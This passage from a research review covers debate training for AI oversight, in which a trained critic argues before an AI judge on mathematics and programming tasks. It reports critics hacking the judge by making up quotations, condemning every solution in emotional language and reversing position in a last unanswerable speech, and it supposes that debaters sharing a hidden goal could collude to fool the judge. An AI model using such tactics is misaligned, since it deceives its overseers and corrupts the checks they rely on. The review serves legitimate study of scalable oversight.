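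The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for instance by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the model reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. Elasky and colleagues had found that such replies added almost nothing without training, so replies may matter more when the critic is learning to mislead.

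In another test, the researchers trained the critic on true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge voted erratically or seldom changed its verdict.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of the problem on the critic's side. They trained debaters on easier competition problems with a much smaller model as the judge. Accuracy improved more with a critic than without one, though less than with training on true answers. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

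The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. Sometimes it called the solution correct in its first speech, then attacked it in its last, when the other side could no longer reply. These tactics also swayed a judge as strong as the debaters, but more slowly.

One likely reason accuracy could rise while the verdicts got worse is that the training compared several attempts at the same problem and rewarded those that did better than the others. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Most of its verdicts on right answers are then mistaken, but a right answer still gets twice as much reward on average as a wrong one. Such a judge may be useful for training but a poor guide to whether to trust a particular answer.

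Wells and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison between methods, because each curve came from a single run and they had spent more effort on the debate instructions. The DeepMind team suspects the task was also too easy. Wells's debaters could already solve most of the problems, and a cap on their reasoning length may have made the task artificially hard.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs to learn alongside the model. The DeepMind team found that critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to a question and selecting for the judge's approval. Without a critic, this selection lowered accuracy. With a critic, accuracy no longer fell, and optimising the critic as well brought no clear further gain. The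 experiment covered only ten programming questions, so it does not settle the matter.

### What mathematics leaves untested

When math problems have known answers, researchers can detect a system exploiting its judge by comparing the judge's verdicts with those answers. Nobody can make that comparison for the tasks where developers most need a judge, such as open-ended research or decisions that involve competing values. The DeepMind team suggests checking the judge against a stronger model that takes no part in training, but that model could miss the same errors as the judge.

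Fixed answers also help the judge. DeepMind's judge could solve two-thirds of the problems itself, and a wrong final number stays wrong however well the solution reads. A research proposal has no such number, so a persuasive bad proposal may be much harder to tell from a good one. But the mathematics test also made judging harder than it needed to be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and finding a flaw in the reasoning did not show that the answer was wrong, because a flawed solution can still reach the right number. A system could therefore earn full reward for bad reasoning.

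The test of hostile behaviour was also mild. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A harmful goal that a system had acquired by itself might be harder to train away. The method also assumes that the debaters compete, but if both shared such a goal, they could cooperate to fool the judge.

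All the judges in these debate-training experiments were AI models. Impersonation like that which fooled Flash Lite would probably not fool a person for long, but a person might believe invented evidence like that produced by Wen's story model. Researchers could test this by repeating Wen's human test on a system trained with a critic. If people caught as many of its errors after training as before, that would be much better evidence that an opponent can protect a human judge.
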